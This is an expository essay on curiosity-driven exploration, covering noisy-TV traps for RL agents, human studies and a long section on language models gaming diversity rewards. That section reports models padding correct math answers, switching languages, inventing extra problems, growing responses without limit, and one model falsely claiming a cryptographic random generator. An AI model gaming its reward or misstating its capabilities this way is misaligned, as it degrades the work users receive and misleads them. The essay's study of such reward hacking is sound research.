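*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal state and no other reward. The agent moves towards states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first nearly every state's representation does, but the resemblance fades for states the agent visits without finding the goal, so it moves on to others.

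They compared it with an RND agent in a four-room maze. The RND agent received a reward for reaching the goal, and this reward had twice the weight of its novelty bonus. In the noisy version, one room added a third coordinate to the agent's position, and the value of that coordinate changed randomly at every step.

Noise did trap the RND agent, but only mildly. The agent spent about two to four times as large a share of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-seeking agent, even after it had discovered the goal, but it did not stay there for good. Without noise, the RND agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts and the goal-seeking agent in 98%. Noise reduced their success by similar amounts, about 11% and 8% respectively.

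Coverage was misleading in this experiment. The random coordinate increased the number of cells in the maze from 121 to 371, and the RND agent visited 91% of them, compared with 36% for the goal-seeking agent. An agent could visit most of the extra cells by staying in the noisy room and letting the coordinate change. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore treat the lower coverage as the better result.

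A second version replaced the noise with an extra direction in which the agent could move freely but never needed to. The RND agent visited 65% of the enlarged space and the goal-seeking agent 40%. RND was exploring as intended, but even without randomness, most of what it explored was useless. Novelty search had a similar problem with the robot swarm, where it kept finding new ways for the robots to run out of energy.

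### Noise made to order

In all these tests, the researchers added the noise themselves, using coin flips, random digits, photographs that appeared at the press of a button, and a coordinate that changed at every step. This is sensible for a controlled experiment, because the researchers then know exactly which part of the world the agent cannot learn. But the tests measure only what happens to an agent once it meets such noise, not how often it would meet any.

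The noise was also unusually easy to separate from everything else, because in most tests it was confined to one region or action and was independent from one moment to the next. Outdoors, a robot's camera would pick up moving leaves, shadows and reflections, which are partly predictable and appear in almost every view. An agent that can recognise pure static could still spend a long time watching the leaves, because its model would keep getting slightly better at predicting them.

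The amount of noise matters as well. Half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid was noise, and the agent started in that half. The nine-room maze had one television, and some agents still learned to reach the goal. The results may differ partly because of the amount of noise and partly because only the maze agents received a task reward.

### Are people distracted by noise?

In two experiments, people faced choices much like those of the curious agents. In one, reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), volunteers chose freely among learning activities of different difficulty, one of which was random and therefore impossible to learn. Hou and colleagues cite this study as the inspiration for Learning Progress Monitoring.

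The researchers then compared mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. The models that fitted best included learning progress as well as the share of correct answers. This supports the idea that people notice whether they are improving, but it doesn't show that they ignore noise, since a model can fit best on average even if the volunteers often chose the random activity.

*The Curse of Optimism* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that people were drawn to randomness much more strongly. Participants searched for rewards in an artificial environment, part of which was highly random and contained no reward. They kept returning to the random part, and those with more reason to expect other rewards were distracted more. An algorithm that seeks novelty matched their behaviour better than one that seeks information.

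The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, people could judge their progress from their answers in each activity. In the second, they had to work out that a whole region was random while they kept seeing things there that they had rarely seen before. Novelty is easier to notice than a lack of progress, for both people and learning algorithms. An explorer who still hopes to find something also has a reason to keep looking.

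## Do language models game rewards for diversity?

Language models have gamed diversity rewards in several recent experiments, usually by adding text that differs from the other answers but doesn't help the reader. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where a program checks the final answer but not the text around it.

### Why developers pay for variety

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Developers then train it to give better answers, which usually concentrates the distribution on a few answers that score well. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, asked four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, picked 53 each time. In *Post-Training Large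 Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only for quality recommended Tokyo in response to 97 of 100 requests for a city to visit.

This sameness is a nuisance in brainstorming and fiction, and it can also hinder training. The usual training method in these studies, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight make the same mistake, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

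The group also lets the designer measure variety by comparing each answer with the others. It has the same role as the population in novelty search, but there is no archive, so an answer that was common a thousand training steps ago can count as new again.

### Three ways to measure difference

The cheapest measure counts shared word sequences. Li and colleagues tested one that looks at runs of four words (strictly, four tokens, which can be parts of words):

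$$\mathrm{Div}(y_i) = \frac{\text{sequences that appear only in } y_i}{\text{all sequences in } y_i}$$

Suppose an answer contains 200 such sequences and 60 of them appear in no other answer, so it scores 0.30. If the model adds a passage with 300 sequences that no other answer contains, the score rises to 360/500, or 0.72. If every answer added the same passage, the score would drop to 60/500, or 0.12. This measure therefore rewards padding, as long as each answer's padding is different.

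A second kind of measure uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen and colleagues put the similarities between each pair of answers in a group into a matrix and use its determinant as the measure. For two answers with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, which is 0 for identical answers, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 1 for unrelated answers.

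Chen and colleagues prefer the determinant to the average distance between answers because two tight clusters can produce a large average. Suppose distance is one minus similarity, and four answers form two pairs of identical answers, with a similarity of −1 between the pairs. Their average distance is 1.33, compared with 1 for four unrelated answers, but their determinant is 0. When Chen and colleagues used average distance in the city test, New Orleans and Asheville accounted for 85 of 100 recommendations. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, although Budapest accounted for 45 recommendations.

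The third option is a trained classifier. Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, trains one on human judgements of whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four jokes share a pun, those two each score 2/3 and the other two score 1. The classifier matched human judgements on 78% of the pairs in a held-out test, so it makes mistakes that a model could learn to exploit during training.

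### Text after the answer

Li and colleagues compared two ways of measuring diversity in mathematics, one based on word sequences and the other on a classifier. For mathematics they built a second classifier that judged whether two solutions used different strategies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,000 problems. A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and they multiplied this by the diversity score, so wrong answers earned nothing however unusual they were.

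The test used four sets of competition problems, with 256 sampled answers per problem. Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 of those answers is correct. If 2 of the 256 answers to a problem are correct, its pass@1 is 0.8% and its pass@128 is about 75%, so pass@128 can be high even when correct answers are rare.

| Reward during training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
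|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Correctness × classifier | 26.9 | 61.0 |

The model trained on word sequences often gamed the reward by switching to another language or musing about how hard the problem was. In one case it gave its final answer and then kept writing under headings such as "What I Learned" and "Score Prediction". Its pass@1 was lower than that of the model trained without any diversity reward, but the difference was small. Scores fell on only three of the four problem sets, and three of the four sets contain just 30 problems each.

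The word-sequence reward did less damage outside mathematics. On general requests, where a learned model scored quality, it did about as well as the classifier on the quality benchmarks. But on a benchmark that counts meaningfully different answers, it averaged 3.59 per request, compared with 5.49 for the classifier, so a lot of the extra variety was in the wording.

The benchmark's classifier is not an independent check, because it was trained on the same human judgements as the classifier that supplied the reward. Asked four times to pick a number, the Llama model trained with DARLING chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of the four answers, it claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, though nothing in the described setup gave it one. Li and colleagues count varied explanations for a repeated answer as diversity, but these explanations don't help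 a user who wanted a random number.

Chen and colleagues saw the same padding when they added the determinant reward to a reward for correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. One problem asked how many coins a girl had. The model correctly answered 110, then started an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

They tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the response, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model then added text that looked related to the question. For example, after correctly working out how long a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved that too.

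Chen and colleagues had success when they replaced the check on the final answer with a learned reward model that scores the whole response. With that change, pass@1 was 76.3, about the same as the 76.8 without a diversity reward, and pass@10 rose from 87.9 to 91.2. They regard the need for a reward model as a limitation, because checking the final answer is a much simpler way to train on reasoning.

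### Answers that grew without limit

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when wrong answers also get the diversity bonus. Their method, DIVER, measures diversity either by how little the answers' text overlaps or by the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight answers and compared four rules for giving the bonus.

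When all answers could earn the diversity bonus, or only wrong ones could, responses grew very long and test accuracy fell badly. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Paying the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems.

The reason is clearest on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, so a serious attempt earns an average reward of 0.05. If padding raises its diversity score from 0.3 to 0.9 and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the padding adds a guaranteed 0.06.

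DIVER was supposed to have a mathematical safeguard against this. At each step of writing, the reward is the change in the diversity score $d$, so the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in Mittal and Gupta's sealed test. For a response of $T$ steps, the total is

$$\gamma^T d(\text{whole response}) - d(\text{question}) = \gamma^T d(\text{whole response})$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and the question itself has a diversity of zero. Hu and colleagues cite a well-known theorem that rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best. For tasks that end, however, the theorem requires the score to be zero at the end, which would make the whole bonus disappear. What remains here is an ordinary bonus for a varied response, and it can make padding more profitable than solving the problem. The experiment with wrong answers suggests that the safeguard did not work in practice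 either.

When only correct answers could earn the diversity bonus, DIVER averaged 42.3 on six mathematics benchmarks with diversity measured by text overlap, and 43.0 with diversity measured by formulas. A version of GRPO without the bonus averaged 40.7.

### Why paying only for correct answers was not always enough

Li and colleagues also gave no reward for wrong answers, yet their model padded its correct ones. Because this condition depends only on the final answer, a model that has already solved the problem can still increase its reward by adding text. The condition does remove the incentive to give up on a problem, which probably caused most of the damage in DIVER's other versions.

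How much more depends on the formula. When the program multiplies correctness by diversity, the padding in the example with 200 word sequences raises the reward for a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.72. DIVER adds a capped bonus instead:

$$r' = 1 + \lambda \min(d, \sigma)$$

for a correct answer, where $\sigma$ is the cap and $\lambda$ is a weight that shrinks during training. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a cap above 0.72, the same padding raises the reward only from 1.03 to about 1.07.

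The small weight may matter less than this suggests. Hu and colleagues' version of GRPO divides reward differences within a group by their spread. If all eight answers are correct, only the bonus varies, so the division cancels $\lambda$. The cap protects better, because an answer that has reached it earns nothing from further padding. But the comparison of the four rules varied which answers could earn the bonus, not the cap, so it does not show how much the cap contributed.

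DIVER's formula measure may also have discouraged padding. Musing about a problem's difficulty contains no formulas, so it earns no reward, although an invented extra problem would earn some. The studies also checked responses differently. Li and colleagues read them and found padding, while Hu and colleagues mainly compared length and accuracy, which might not reveal a few irrelevant sentences after a correct answer. Hu and colleagues also had a separate language model rank responses on qualities including relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, which makes heavy padding unlikely.

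A designer could instead measure diversity only up to the final answer. Hu and colleagues tried a cruder cutoff, measuring only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, and found performance was best when the measure covered the whole response. Stopping at the answer would remove the reward for text after it, but a model could still pad its reasoning before the answer.

### Stories with different names

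Stories have no correct answer, so designers have to decide which differences matter. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, chose genre, style, tone and the names that appear. A language model judge sorted each story into one of nine genres, three styles and three tones. The reward was higher when a group of ten stories was spread evenly over these categories.

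The reward for names was

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v \in Q}\frac{g(v)-1}{G-1}\right)^{h}$$

where $Q$ is the set of names in a story, $g(v)$ is the number of stories in the group that contain the name $v$, $G$ is the size of the group and $h$ was set to 5. If a story has four names and one of them appears in all ten stories, the reward is $0.75^5$, or about 0.24. Adding 12 new names would raise it to about 0.72 without changing the plot. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos foresaw this and capped the number of names that could count, using the original model's average. With a cap of four, the 12 extra names earn nothing.

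They also rewarded a story for diversity only if it passed at least two of three checks: it followed the prompt, reached an ending and contained no commentary about itself. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on novels and stories to widen its range. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the whole procedure raised the average diversity reward from 0.378 to 0.705 and the average quality score from 0.922 to 0.990.

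These scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so the human ratings are better evidence. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity, while Chen and colleagues' method scored 4.01 and 2.82. People did not rate the original model's stories, so the ratings don't show how much training improved the model.

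One variant replaced these rewards with the distance between the stories' embeddings. During reinforcement learning, that distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230, but the score for varied style fell from 0.546 to 0.237, below the original model's 0.291. Variety in tone also fell, so the stories became more alike in two ways that a reader would notice.

A competing method that gives more weight to stories far apart in their embeddings did even worse. It had the largest embedding distance of any method, but fewer than 2% of its stories counted as complete, and people rated the stories' quality at 1.79.

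### When the judge becomes the target

Language models can game a judge even when the reward doesn't include diversity. OMNI's judge only filtered a list of tasks, whereas the judges here supply the reward that training maximises. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write fiction for a judge with a fixed checklist of criteria. The reward kept climbing towards its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model's stories stalled at around 55% to 65% after a few hundred training steps.

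In their alternative, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. It compares stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average reward cannot reach the maximum. The judge starts with one criterion and gets another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and when there are four criteria, the other three carry 1/6 each.

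The win rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300, and people preferred the new model's stories to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons. The outputs also stayed more varied, with an entropy ratio of 0.93 compared with 0.73 for the fixed checklist, although the training did not reward variety directly. This suggests that some of the loss of variety that diversity rewards try to correct comes from training too long against fixed criteria. The benefit may be temporary, since the criteria stop changing once the last one has been added.

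### More weight on diversity

Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm. Chen and colleagues found something similar in tests on school mathematics when they gave diversity more weight. They also varied a number added to the diagonal of the similarity matrix. A larger number softens the penalty for similar answers. When the number is 1, an answer in a group of four gets a bonus of about 0.22 if all four are identical and 0.69 if they are unrelated. When it is 0.1, the bonuses are −2.02 and 0.10, so the penalty for repetition is much larger.

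| Weight on diversity | Number added | New four-word sequences | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 77.7 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

Up to a point, more diversity had almost no downside and made it more likely that at least one of ten answers would be right. In the last row, a single answer was correct much less often, and even the best of ten did worse than with milder settings. On general instructions, lowering the added number from 1 to 0.1 cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

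These settings change how much diversity counts, not how long the model trains or how capable it is. Chen and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for three passes through the data. The padding they and Li and colleagues describe comes from models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. A stronger model might find better solutions and have less need to pad, or it might produce padding that a reward model cannot recognise. No one deliberately searched for answers that would fool the classifier or the reward model, so their success is weaker evidence than the failures of the simpler measures.

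The mathematics models may also have tended to pad their answers before they were trained with the diversity reward. They had learned to continue text from documents that probably include long lists of problems, so they would be likely to go on to another problem after an answer. In that case, the diversity reward may only have preserved and strengthened the tendency, which makes it hard to say how readily other models would develop it.

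### Is varied sampling curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should not call this kind of variety curiosity. A language model's weights are normally fixed during use, so making its choices more random or picking the best of many answers changes its output without improving its predictions.

They call a system "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions based on what it is likely to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context window. A fifth condition, choosing its own questions, applies to open-ended research. In their example, two agents study a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order, while the other keeps rival hypotheses, works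 out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and runs that one first.

A diversity reward changes the model's weights because it acts during training. But Amayuelas and colleagues also object to rewards computed from the model's own output, and that objection applies here. A reward for unusual word sequences depends only on how an answer compares with others in the group, so the model can increase it without finding out anything about the problem.

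The argument is partly about terminology, and it does not show that varied sampling is a poor way to search. DARLING's classifier made the model more likely to get at least one correct answer in 128 attempts, although the model met none of the conditions for curiosity. Trying many different answers may be enough when a program can check each one quickly, but it is a worse strategy when each attempt is a week-long laboratory experiment.

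Meeting the conditions would not prevent gaming either. Amayuelas and colleagues describe the noisy-TV problem and the move to rewarding learning progress, but their third condition accepts prediction error as one way to measure what an agent might learn from an action. An agent rewarded for prediction error while browsing the web could keep reloading a page that shows a random quotation each time.
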